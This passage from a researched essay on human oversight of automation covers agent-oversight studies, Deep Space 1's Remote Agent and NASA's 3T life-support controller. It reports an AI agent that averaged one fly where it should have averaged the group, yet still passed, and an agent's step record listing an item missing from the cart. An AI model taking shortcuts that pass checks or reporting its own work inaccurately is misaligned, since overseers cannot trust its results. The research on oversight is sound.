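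One of the ten challenges Klein and colleagues set out in 2004 was directability, which means that people can change what a machine is doing as conditions and priorities change. One method was to give the machine policies, explicit limits on its behavior that people can alter without rewriting its code. In the pump example, a policy might be "do not switch pumps without approval." This would protect the healthy pump, but the diagnosis would still be wrong, so people would still need the command to exclude the sensor.

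They also wanted automation to signal when it was nearing its limits. On the 747, this might have been a message that the autopilot was using most of its available roll control and that the amount was rising. Like Norman, they warned that a fixed threshold tends to trigger such a message too early or too late.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that do not give people these signals. It distinguishes over-trust, which is letting a machine act freely in a situation it cannot handle, from under-reliance, which is holding it back from work it could do. Its example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers, which NASA managed closely through a large team of engineers because it did not fully trust the rovers' autonomous capabilities. An opaque system makes both mistakes more likely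 because its supervisor has little evidence of what it can handle.

### The same problem in AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to turn a request in ordinary language into a plan, then carries out the plan with tools such as a web browser or code editor. Many agents have better controls than the fault-management programs of the 1980s. Users can often edit the plan, approve important actions or take over partway through. If the argument above is right, these controls should be of limited use to people who cannot find the agent's errors.

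In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find an agent's errors. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays a record of its steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's record, which listed three items in a restaurant order when the cart contained only two. A display of a system's steps is therefore useful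 only if it is accurate.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

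For the third study, the researchers built an interface around requirements and assumptions, linked to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. But when they missed one, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

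Catching 13 of 24 errors is a rate of 54%, below the 68% the flight controller needed to break even. At that rate, the controller's gain of 0.8 minutes per alarm would become a loss of about 0.35 minutes. The comparison is only illustrative, because a flight controller knows the equipment far better than these participants knew the websites. The study also covered only one agent, and participants checked its work only after it had finished. Still, it suggests that a better display may make people faster and more confident without making them better at finding errors.

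Some participants also wanted more ways to correct the agent. Four wished they could return to a faulty step, change it and continue from there. When the agent stopped to ask for approval, four wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting its proposal.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, reached a similar conclusion through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh do not say how many people they observed. They argue that users need to know about the agent, observe its work and control its behavior before they can intervene effectively. A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Developers of the agents they had seen put most of their effort into intervention,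 partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results. Instead it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. A less typical fly would have given a wrong result. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

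Such reviews can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite an earlier study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Few people would take that long to check such a simple answer.

The laboratory also had a much quicker check. In a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it does not, there is an error earlier in the analysis. An expert can read the plot in seconds because it shows one thing they know must be true. The plot can still miss errors. If the agent confuses a programming language that numbers frames from 0 with one that numbers them from 1, every label shifts by one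 frame and the plot still looks plausible.

The fieldwork shows in detail how errors escape notice, but it comes from one laboratory and gives no error rates. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who use coding agents also do a good deal of supervision before the agent starts, by setting limits and working on the plan with it. These users have more than an off switch, but limits set in advance can only address problems they expect.

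*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that offers something close to the command the flight controller needed. PISTA pauses after each significant step and shows the formula and data it used. The user can correct that step, and the agent then redoes any later steps that depend on it. All eight people who tried an early version found such corrections useful, but five hesitated to make them because they could not predict what else would change. The researchers then made PISTA keep the original sequence next to the corrected one, so that users could compare the two and go back. Sixteen people later tried both PISTA and an ordinary agent, and reported catching errors with PISTA that they would have missed by checking only the finished spreadsheet.

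## Deep Space 1's Remote Agent, first built without a role for ground operators

In May 1999 an intelligent system called the Remote Agent ran parts of Deep Space 1, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft, for about 35 hours. Engineers at Ames Research Center and JPL had built the first version in 1995, which left people on the ground almost nothing to do once they had set its goals. The team added ways to observe and correct the software later, when it began working with the spacecraft's operators.

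### Entering orbit without help from Earth

The team started in May 1995 and tested its prototype that October on a simulated arrival at Saturn, based on the Cassini mission that NASA was then preparing. A spacecraft reaching Saturn has to fire its main engine to slow down, or it will fly past. Pell, Bernard and colleagues, in *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype*, give the window for entering orbit as two hours. A radio signal takes longer than that to travel to Earth and back, so advice from the ground about a failed engine would come too late.

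Cassini's engineers had already solved this problem for their own spacecraft. If the engine shut down during the burn, Cassini's software would switch to the backup engine, restart the same sequence and recalculate how much the spacecraft still had to slow down. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues point out in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that this worked only for one maneuver, because the software could not write a new sequence. The Remote Agent could write new sequences, and it reached orbit in the simulation despite many kinds of failure, including some caused by mistakes in the simulator. NASA then chose it for Deep Space 1, a mission for testing new technologies, which launched in October 1998.

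### Following one task through the software

The Remote Agent had three main parts: a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. The project's final report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), illustrates how they worked together with a navigation task, in which Deep Space 1 photographed asteroids to work out its position.

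The operators' goal might simply be to spend an hour a day on navigation. The planner's model of the spacecraft includes the rule that navigation requires pictures of asteroids, so the planner gets a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and adds a task to photograph them. Another rule is that the camera must point at the asteroid throughout, so the planner adds a turn beforehand and schedules the pictures for when the spacecraft is holding still. It also adds up the power all the tasks need. Running the ion engine, which produces a weak thrust for long periods, takes 2,416 watts, so the planner may have to leave an instrument off.

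Each task in the finished plan has a range of permitted start and end times. As each task comes due, the executive breaks it into commands. For example, the camera has to be on before it can take pictures, so the executive sends a command to its power switch.

Livingstone receives a copy of the command and predicts that the switch sensor should read "on" and that current should be flowing. If neither happens, it searches for the most likely combination of working and failed parts that would produce these readings. Here, a stuck switch is a likely explanation. If current were flowing and only the switch sensor read "off", a faulty sensor would be more likely. Mitchell's method for finding the faulty adder was similar, but it assumed that only one part had failed, while Livingstone can consider several failures at once.

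The executive then requests a repair, and Livingstone supplies it one step at a time. A step might be resending the command or resetting a device. The picture task stays active during the repair if the plan allowed enough spare time. If every repair fails, the executive drops the whole plan, puts the spacecraft in a safe standby state and requests a new plan that doesn't use the camera. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan on Deep Space 1's computer.

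Because none of these steps needs a person, the spacecraft is hard to follow from Earth. Even with a copy of the plan, operators would not know exactly when a task would start or which repair the executive had just tried. Pell and colleagues called this "a fundamental cultural change in the way spacecraft will be operated".

### What the prototype left out

In their paper on mission operations, Pell and colleagues describe how the prototype handled each of a ground team's usual tasks. People supplied the goals, and the software did the planning, sequencing and fault recovery. It was supposed to notify the ground of any failure and the steps it had taken. But the entry for monitoring reads "support for ground monitoring was not addressed", and the team had not worked out what the spacecraft and the ground would send each other. The team also had not dealt with software upgrades or retrieving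 science data.

The problem was simpler than in some of the programs Malin's group had studied. The prototype's plans, predictions and diagnoses already existed as explicit data, because its parts had to exchange them. But nobody had built a way to show those data to a person or to send a person's corrections back to the prototype.

Operators wanted to command the spacecraft in detail in some situations, and to force it into a stable state while they analyzed a problem. They also wanted to turn off automatic fault responses during a repair, correct the software's interpretation of events and monitor the spacecraft's health. But the prototype would have required them to go from managing every command to delegating everything "in one big jump".

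The team therefore extended the design before the flight. Deep Space 1 flew only a subset of the capabilities described below.

### Changing the goals during the mission

The prototype needed goals for only one short scenario. The new version stored goals for the whole mission in a mission profile, and a new component, the mission manager, selected the goals for each planning period. A period might last a few hours during an asteroid encounter or several days during a quiet cruise.

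Operators could now add, change or delete goals during flight. They could not load every radio session before launch, because many missions share the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, which settles its schedule only a few weeks ahead. Scientists were also likely to want new targets after seeing the first results.

An operator would check a new goal against a copy of the profile on the ground and then send it to the spacecraft. The goal took effect only in the next plan. If a goal was urgent, operators had to order the spacecraft into standby and make it plan again, which interrupted whatever it was doing. A goal could pass the check and still not fit, because operators did not know the spacecraft's exact state. In that case the planner would drop or postpone lower-priority goals and request guidance.

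### Choosing how much to delegate

The new design also let operators command the spacecraft at several levels of detail. The more detail they sent, the less the software decided.

| Level | What operators send | What the Remote Agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Goals | Which activities to carry out, when, and with which commands |
| Partial autonomy | Goals and some specific activities | The rest of the plan and the commands |
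| Ground-based planning | A complete plan | How to carry out each activity |
| Sequencing | A file of timed commands | Nothing |
| Real-time commanding | Commands to run immediately | Nothing about those commands, but its own plan keeps running |

With the prototype, operators could set goals but had to accept the software's way of achieving them. Now they could also specify the method. If a solar panel had opened only partway, for example, they could command a fast turn to shake it loose, which the planner's rules would normally forbid. They could also combine levels, perhaps letting the software plan navigation while they scheduled the science instruments by hand.

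Detailed commands put more responsibility on the operators. The planner had no information about what a command file contained, so the operators had to make sure that the fast turn did not coincide with a photograph. Real-time commands ran alongside everything else with no check for conflicts.

Pell and colleagues expected operators to start with timed commands, as on any other mission, then try plans made on the ground and hand over more control as they gained confidence. They called this gradual handover incremental autonomy. They used the term variable autonomy, another name for adjustable autonomy, for letting operators choose how much control to keep in each phase of a mission or for each activity.

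### Correcting a diagnosis

NASA's 1991 study described an operator who repaired a fault but had no way to tell the program. The Remote Agent could have had the same problem. Once it had marked a device as failed, it would not use that device again, even if engineers on the ground got it working.

The team added a message that let operators set a device's status themselves. Livingstone's model treated some sensors as parts that could fail, so in principle an operator could mark a sensor as stuck and leave the device it measured marked as healthy. The flight controller with the faulty pressure sensor needed essentially this command.

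Operators could use a separate message to mark a device usable or unusable regardless of its health. If a data recorder showed signs of wearing out, they could keep it out of routine work and save it for an important observation.

The operators might be wrong about a device's condition. If they marked a broken device as healthy, the software would try to use it, diagnose the fault again and lose some time. If they marked a working device as failed while it was in use, the software would begin a recovery as if the failure were real.

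Even a correct message could do harm if it arrived at the wrong moment. If a message lowering the spacecraft's maximum turning speed arrived just as a turn began, the turn would take longer than the plan allowed, and the plan would fail. For such changes, operators would send the new value as a goal, so that the planner could schedule the change and allow for its effects. A device newly marked as healthy came back into use only with the next plan, unless operators forced the spacecraft to replan immediately.

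### From a single tone to debugging data

Operators could also choose how much the spacecraft reported. The least detailed level was a beacon, a radio signal with four possible tones. One tone meant that all was well, another that the spacecraft had something interesting but not urgent to report, a third that it needed contact soon, and the last that there was an emergency. Operators could check the tone every day with a low-cost antenna, whereas full radio sessions typically took place once a week.

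Operators who wanted more detail could receive a short summary of completed goals, or the plans with a record of the executive's commands and Livingstone's diagnoses. At the lowest level, they could receive raw sensor readings and debugging data from individual programs. They could ask for raw data on the instruments they were running and summaries of everything else.

Raw readings are hard to interpret without the plans and diagnoses. For example, a rise in current means little to someone who does not know which task is running. The team also built displays for these data, including a diagram called Stanley that colored each component by its condition.

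The tones were a flawed means of supervision because the beacon software chose among them using the Remote Agent's own conclusions about the spacecraft's health. If the Remote Agent missed a problem, the tone could indicate that the spacecraft was healthy.

### How long the flight was meant to last

According to Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, the Remote Agent was originally going to control the spacecraft for the whole mission, but ended up with partial control for two weeks. Bernard and colleagues, who ran the experiment, instead report that the Remote Agent became an experiment of at most six days when the project adopted flight software from another mission, Mars Pathfinder, in March 1997.

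To build confidence, the team prepared a 12-hour run with a plan made on the ground. It also prepared a six-day run with planning on board. In March 1999 the project limited the experiment to 12 hours of engine thrust, and the team replaced the six-day run with a two-day one.

The project had reserved three weeks from 10 May, including time for a second attempt. A problem with the spacecraft used up the first week, and managers took back the third to prepare for an asteroid encounter. With one week left, the team skipped the 12-hour run and went straight to the two-day one.

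### The first run

Soon after the run began on Monday, 17 May, the team noticed that the planner was trying and abandoning many more options than an identical copy on the ground had done the day before. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the two copies had different lists of asteroids, so they had been solving slightly different problems.

The engineers spotted this on a simple graph of the planner's progress. They could observe the planner, but they had not predicted what it would do. Bernard and colleagues admit that their own discomfort was "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy".

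When a simulated failure then kept the camera from switching off, the software made a new plan that left the camera on. It turned the spacecraft, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. But around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realized that the software had not shut the engine off on time.

Telemetry showed the messages passing between the software's parts, which helped the engineers narrow down the cause. The Remote Agent had stopped carrying out its plan, but it had not crashed, abandoned the plan, or failed to send just one command. The engineers sent the executive low-level commands to get more information and then ended the run. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger.

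By late afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock between two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. If a signal arrives after a thread has checked for it but before the thread starts waiting, the thread can miss it and wait forever. The other thread may then wait forever for a reply. Programmers prevent this by protecting these steps from interruption, but the executive lacked this protection in one place.

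Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist on the team, told the trade journalist John McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. Muscettola also credited the Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible causes. The final report instead describes engineers using telemetry to rule out causes. In that account the software did less, and the case for letting people observe it is stronger.

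Besides testing, engineers could look for such errors with model checking, which systematically explores the possible orders of events in a program. In 1997 researchers had applied it to another part of the executive and found several errors of the same kind. According to Freed and colleagues, a later study concluded that more automated tools would very likely have caught the deadlock before the flight.

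### What operators could do about the deadlock

The operators could see that something was wrong, query the executive and shut the software down. But the error was in the code that carried out the Remote Agent's plans, not in its conclusions about any device, so they could not have fixed the problem by changing a device's status.

The engineers quickly wrote a patch, but the project decided not to send it to the spacecraft because the engineers had not tested it enough. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. They prepared and tested it overnight, in about 10 hours, along with a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the deadlock happened again. The project considered another deadlock unlikely in such a short run.

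In the second run, on Friday, 21 May, the team simulated three failures by feeding the software false readings. The software reset an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, correctly attributed another fault to a sensor rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck closed.

One real problem was that a message about the ion engine never reached the Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The team never found out why the message disappeared. The error turned out to be harmless, and the run continued. Repeating such messages at intervals would have prevented the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of an experiment.

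The two runs lasted 29 hours and six hours, according to McHale. The team estimated that it had met 70% of its objectives by the end of the first run, and it completed the rest in the second. The objectives included changing goals from the ground, running low-level commands and updating the software's record of the spacecraft's state, so several of the operators' new controls worked in flight. However, the runs demonstrated particular functions, mostly in situations the team had prepared, and 35 hours is too short to show how reliable the software would be over a long mission.

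### Whether full autonomy was the right place to start

Pell and colleagues had two reasons for building a fully autonomous version first. On some missions, nobody can help at certain times, so the software must manage by itself. They also thought that if they achieved full autonomy in a general, reusable form, they could extend it to a wider range of missions.

The Saturn scenario supports the first reason, because a better display on Earth cannot help a spacecraft that has to restart its engine before a reply can arrive. But people can still check the software before the burn and correct it afterward. Deep Space 1 used the software during an ordinary cruise, when the ground team both could and needed to intervene.

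The rework gives some support to the second reason. The team kept the planner, executive and Livingstone, and added the mission manager and an interface for ground operators. The interface needed only eight types of message and three new types of task, partly because operators could send messages in the same form that the software's parts already used with each other. But the team still had to modify the planner and executive to link one plan to the next, and work out when each kind of update would be safe.

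Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, are more critical of this approach. They cite the Remote Agent as an early example of software designed to work without people, and argue that designers must include teamwork from the beginning instead of adding "a thin veneer of user interface widgets" at the end. The Remote Agent's additions were more than an interface, since an operator's message could change what the planner did.

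Their criticism applies better to the unfinished work. Bernard and colleagues call writing the mission's goals "a black art" that only one or two team members could perform. Operators could change the goals in principle, but they depended on the developers to do it. The team also finished most of its ground displays late. One display, which showed the plan's progress, gave wrong information when telemetry packets went missing.

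It is hard to say whether involving operators earlier would have saved money. The prototype cost $500,000, the work on Deep Space 1's original flight software cost another $4.5 million, and the flight experiment cost $3 million, but these figures do not show how much was spent on the operators' controls.

By the time Pell and colleagues described those controls, they no longer saw full autonomy as the whole goal. They wanted to "minimize the necessity, but maximize the capability, for human interaction with the spacecraft". They also argued that if operators handle the hardest cases, programmers have less knowledge to build into the software in advance. On a ten-year journey to Pluto, for instance, the software might run the cruise while people planned most of the one-day flyby. Trying to include everything from the start delays the system's first use, and developers need feedback from that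 use to decide what to build next.

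## A life-support controller that engineers learned to adjust

In 1998 Barney Pell, who had worked on the Remote Agent, and Debra Schreckenghost, who had worked on NASA's 1991 study, joined Dorais, Bonasso and another colleague in describing the software that astronauts would need at a base on Mars. Their paper, *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, contrasted this software with "black box" autonomy, in which a system runs prewritten commands and treats any people it detects as objects in its surroundings. Designers usually decide in advance how much a system will do without help, and many systems let users choose only between automatic and manual operation.

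A system with adjustable autonomy can switch among many levels of autonomy while it operates. A person, another system or the software itself can make the change. Dorais and colleagues list four things that can vary and illustrate them with a Mars rover.

| What can vary | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the commands | "Go straight 10 meters" | "Find evidence of stratification in a rock" |
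| Number of subsystems under automatic control | Driving only | Driving and science equipment |
| When the software overrides a person | It carries out every command | It blocks a command that would cause harm |
| How long it runs without help | A day | A year |

These can change separately. An astronaut might take over the camera while the rover keeps driving itself, or steer by hand while the software prevents mistakes such as draining the batteries.

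The main argument for automation on Mars was that it would save crew time. One plan for a 600-day stay gave each crew member an hour a day to monitor, calibrate, maintain and repair equipment. In a 90-day test on the ground, four people had each spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need and engineers outside supported them around the clock. Software would therefore have to do most of the routine work on Mars. But people would still have to calibrate sensors, replace worn parts and deal with surprises, and each of these jobs would require them to take part of the system out of the software's control temporarily.

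### Three layers of control

NASA's Johnson Space Center and a contractor, TRACLabs, had already built software with this kind of flexibility. They called it 3T, for its three tiers, and had first used it on robots that ran for a few hours at a time.

The bottom layer consists of small control programs called skills. Each reads sensors and adjusts equipment, for example by adding acid or base to hold a liquid at a set pH. The middle layer, the sequencer, follows stored procedures to turn skills on and off, and checks the results. If it turns on a heater and the room does not get warmer, it might turn on a second heater. The top layer is a planner that schedules activities days or weeks ahead. In a space habitat, it might set the dates for planting and harvesting crops.

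The layers work at different speeds, so a pump can respond within seconds while the planner plans next month's harvest. Each layer must also detect when its own methods are failing. A skill that can no longer hold the pH notifies the sequencer, which tries another procedure. If none works, the sequencer puts the equipment in a safe state, and the planner can look for another way to reach the goal. Unlike the Remote Agent, 3T had no separate program for diagnosis, so people had to find the cause of any fault that its procedures did not cover.

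A person can replace any layer. Someone replacing the planner chooses the strategy and leaves the sequencer to carry it out, while someone replacing the sequencer decides which valve to open next.

### Moving air between people and wheat

Jones (2019) points out in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* that engineers have usually assumed a life-support system that recycles most of its air and water needs software to supervise the whole system and save the crew work. Johnson Space Center tried 3T for part of this job in the fall of 1997, when four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days.

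Wheat in a second chamber absorbed carbon dioxide and produced enough oxygen for one of the four crew members. Conventional equipment supplied the other three. During part of the test, engineers burned the crew's solid waste every four days, which used oxygen and produced more carbon dioxide for the wheat. 3T moved the gases among the chambers, storage tanks and incinerator. It also planned ahead, since it had to start storing oxygen about a day before each burn. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues report in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* that 3T ran continuously from 6 October to 19 December.

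In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the control workstation, or 112 hours a week. The gas-transfer software needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each burn and three for each harvest. With a burn every four days and a harvest every 16 to 20 days, that comes to 18 to 20 hours a week. The earlier tests used different equipment, so the comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it was. People still had to staff the 1997 test around the clock to run the systems that 3T did not control, according to *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003), so they never had to rely on the software alone.

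Engineers could suspend automatic control of one gas, reroute it by hand and then return it to 3T's control, while 3T continued to control the other gas. They could also change the target gas levels and alarm thresholds without interrupting automatic control. They could prevent 3T from injecting carbon dioxide while people were in the plant chamber.

Returning control to the software can be riskier than taking it away. Freed and colleagues point out that the software cannot always confirm what a person has done. If an engineer forgets to reopen a valve, the software may operate as though it were open. In the 1997 test, engineers sent their manual commands through 3T, which left those commands in force until the engineers ended manual control. The software also kept monitoring the equipment during manual control, so it could still raise an alarm and had up-to-date readings when it took over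 again. These measures do not help when someone turns a valve by hand, unless a sensor registers the change.

Calibrating an oxygen sensor shows why engineers need to be able to take over part of a controller while the rest stays automatic. The sensor gives high readings during calibration. If 3T acted on them, it would remove oxygen from the chamber until the real level was too low. Engineers therefore took the sensor offline first, and 3T adapted its control to work without it. *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, advises against shutting down the whole controller instead, because that makes it harder to return to full automatic control.

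Some corrections required new instructions. For example, engineers found a flow controller installed with its signals reversed, so that the command for "flow" stopped the gas. They wrote a control procedure that reversed the signals again, which was cheaper than reinstalling the part.

### Recycling wastewater

The 3T group then worked with Johnson Space Center's water engineers on equipment that turned wastewater into drinking water. Volunteers supplied the wastewater by donating urine and using showers and sinks in the laboratory. Bacteria first removed organic matter and ammonia. A reverse osmosis unit forced the water through membranes to remove inorganic compounds, leaving a salty brine. An evaporator recovered more water from the brine, and a final unit removed the remaining impurities with resin beds and ultraviolet lamps. The four subsystems had more than 200 sensors and actuators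 (devices that move or switch equipment). Software ran the two lower layers of 3T, but the engineers did the planner's job themselves for most of the test.

The water engineers had good reason to be cautious about the software. In the spring of 2000, when only the first two subsystems were running, the computers controlling the bacteria's pumps began to reset unpredictably, which stopped the pumps. The bacteria could survive only five or six hours without fresh wastewater. After the first failure, the engineers needed two weeks to grow a new colony. Nobody could explain the resets, and the software ran normally for days between them.

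The water team first assigned people to watch the controls day and night. When the resets became more frequent, they took both subsystems "off controls" and ran them by hand. This was reasonable, since they thought a pump was much less likely to fail than the controller. The cause of the resets turned out to be a failing power supply, not the software. The control engineers replaced the power supply, but the water team waited two weeks before turning automatic control back on. They kept up the round-the-clock shifts until the software detected a real failure in one of the pumps that fed the bacteria.

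All four subsystems began running together in January 2001. For the first two weeks, the water team's manager required someone to be there at night and on weekends. Freed and colleagues report that the engineers began leaving the system alone overnight after three months, but Bonasso and colleagues, who give a more detailed history, say this happened at the end of the first month. They also mention three months, but as the period when the test engineers needed to be able to command the equipment at every level, which may explain the difference.

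During that period, an engineer could operate a single pump, valve or relay, run a whole procedure such as flushing out the brine, or start or stop automatic control of one subsystem. Engineers had to give these commands from inside the laboratory because the developers, for security reasons, had not tried to provide remote control. An engineer at home could see the data but had to drive in to correct anything.

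The software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours (282 days), or 98.75% of the test period. Both accounts give the downtime as about six hours a month, but the remaining 84 hours come to about nine hours a month. Dividing 84 by the roughly 14 months from February 2001 to April 2002, when the team stopped running the equipment, would give six, although neither account explains the figure this way. The record probably leaves out the first two months, because the main test ended on 25 December 2001 and 282 days before that was mid-March, when the team restarted the test with smaller resin beds.

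"Unattended" meant that nobody had to be in the laboratory. Engineers from the team that had built the software still took turns checking the data every six hours, including weekends. The figure also measures the software rather than the equipment, which staff had to halt about 25 times because of hardware failures.

The record is still impressive for experimental equipment, but the evidence comes from the people who built 3T. They also worked on the ground, where they could go to the laboratory and replace broken parts. During the test they replaced almost every computer in the control system.

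### The twenty-minute purge flag

The bacteria that removed ammonia lived on the inner walls of eight coiled tubes, each 300 feet long. Midway through the test, engineers had to start purging individual tubes by hand. This often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown.

The pressure reading was correct, and shutting down would have been the right response to a fault, but the software had no information that an engineer had caused the drop. The engineers could have put up with the shutdowns or turned off automatic control of the subsystem during each purge. With automatic control off, they would have had to do its other work by hand. This included keeping the water in a separator tank at the right level, because the reverse osmosis unit drew from that tank and air could ruin the unit's membranes.

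Instead, the developers added a flag, a marker in the software's memory that is either present or absent, and changed the shutdown procedure to check for it before acting. They also added a "Purge By Staff" option to the main display, which an engineer selected before starting a purge. Selecting it set the flag and started a twenty-minute timer. If the pressure fell too low during that time, the software still displayed a warning but did not shut anything down. When the timer ran out, it removed the flag, and the automatic shutdown worked again.

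The engineer corrected the software without switching it off, suspending one response to one condition for a limited time while the software went on controlling the rest of the equipment. The timer also meant that nobody had to remember to restore the shutdown, which a switch with no time limit might have left disabled for weeks. The main drawback was that a real loss of pressure during those twenty minutes would produce only a warning, and the engineer would have to act on it.

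The operator in NASA's 1991 example also had information that the program lacked. The purge flag let engineers give the software one such fact, that staff were purging a tube. But the engineers could not have created the flag themselves, and they would have had to go back to the developers to add any other fact of this kind.

3T made such changes fairly easy. The sequencer took each procedure from a library when needed, so developers could replace a procedure while the equipment was running. They tested new procedures on simulated equipment first. After the first month, they also discussed each change with the water team at a weekly meeting before installing it. The meeting gave the water engineers a say in how the software worked, but an unforeseen correction might have to wait several days. In the nitrogen leak test that Malin described, by contrast, the flight controller could edit the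 program's instructions immediately.

The water engineers could make other corrections on their own because the developers had anticipated them. For example, the evaporator's wick collected salt and needed replacing about every 45 days. Before changing it, the staff marked the evaporator as unavailable. The reverse osmosis unit then sent its brine to an overflow tank and kept working.

Engineers also adjusted the system to be more autonomous. The growing bacteria narrowed the tubes and could block them. To loosen the growth, the staff raised the airflow through each tube for several minutes, eventually coming in at night and on weekends to do it. They sometimes forgot or came late, and tubes clogged. The engineer in charge of the bacteria asked whether 3T's top layer, which the test had hardly used, could take over the task.

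The developers wrote a scheduler that checked the tubes once an hour. It ranked each tube by how its pressure compared with the maximum allowed and by the time since it was last cleared, then raised the airflow in the highest-ranked tube. The staff could change the maximum pressure for each tube. By the end of the test, the software was clearing one tube an hour, day and night, although staff still had to help clear a few by hand. Bonasso and colleagues believe the bacteria would not have remained usable through the second half of the test without the scheduler. They regard the request as their most rewarding success, partly because the engineer had understood the software well enough to suggest a new use for it.

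The group later worked on making procedures easier to share between people and software. *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes tools for writing spaceflight procedures that a person, a computer or both together can carry out.

### Pumps that kept running

The most damaging failures occurred when parts of the software lost contact with one another. About every six weeks, faulty data from the center's wider network caused the sequencer to stop reading messages. Unread messages then built up on the computer that relayed them. After about an hour, the relay program crashed and caused the skills to crash as well.

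When the software failed, the pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. These failures always seemed to come between the last check, at around 11 p.m., and the staff's arrival about six hours later. One night, a pump was emptying the evaporator's water tank when the software failed. The pump ran the tank dry and then pushed air into the resin beds, which the staff had to repack by hand. Another time, the pump feeding the bacteria was running slowly when the software failed. The reverse osmosis unit emptied the separator tank and sucked air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them.

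Stopping the controller had not stopped the equipment, so anyone who shut down the skills at the wrong moment, without first putting the pumps in a safe state, could have caused the same damage.

The developers responded by adding watchdog timers, which trigger a safe response if one program goes too long without receiving anything from another. If a subsystem's skills received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, they put that subsystem in a protected state, which for the evaporator meant turning off the heaters and the water pump. Five minutes was well short of the hour or so the skills themselves took to crash. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the timers prevented further damage from network failures for the rest of the test.

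The developers also made 3T easier to restart. Every thirty seconds, the software recorded what each subsystem was doing. After a power cut or repair, the sequencer read the last record and compared it with the current positions of the valves and pumps. If the reverse osmosis unit had stopped twenty minutes into one stage of its cycle, it could continue from there. The staff didn't have to work out by hand what the system had been doing.

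### Engineers who had stopped watching

Once the system ran well by itself, the water engineers used its data for research but rarely looked at the equipment while it was running. Freed and colleagues report that when something went wrong, the engineers took considerable time to work out what state the system was in and what had happened before the fault. This delay was a drawback of successful automation, since an engineer who had been at the controls all day would already have known much of this.

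Over a year, pressure sensors, flow meters and pumps slowly wore out, often with symptoms that came and went. At first, neither the water team nor the control engineers could tell whether a given problem was in the software or the hardware. They needed about six months with the equipment before they could identify the causes easily.

The developers gave the engineers displays that they could open on their office computers. The main view was a diagram of the pipes, tanks and pumps, with the most important readings beside them. Clicking on a part brought up more detail. Engineers could also plot past readings and read a description of how each subsystem's controls worked. After the developers added the watchdog timers, the displays could show how long the sequencer and the skills had been out of contact.

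However, the saved data had gaps. The engineer responsible for the reverse osmosis unit needed to count how often the software had cleaned the unit's membranes. Each cleaning took at most four minutes, but the log recorded readings only every five minutes, so it missed many cleanings. The software was sending out new readings every fifteen seconds, and the developers used these to detect each cleaning and add a yes-or-no entry to the log.

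A larger gap was that the displays mainly showed the state of the equipment and little of what the sequencer was doing or why. An engineer might see that a valve had closed but not which procedure had closed it. In the laboratory, the control engineers regularly used a record of the sequencer's procedures to find the causes of faults. Near the end of the test, they made this record available online for two weeks. No important faults occurred in that time, so the trial gave little evidence of how much the record would have helped someone working remotely.

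### Liaison agents

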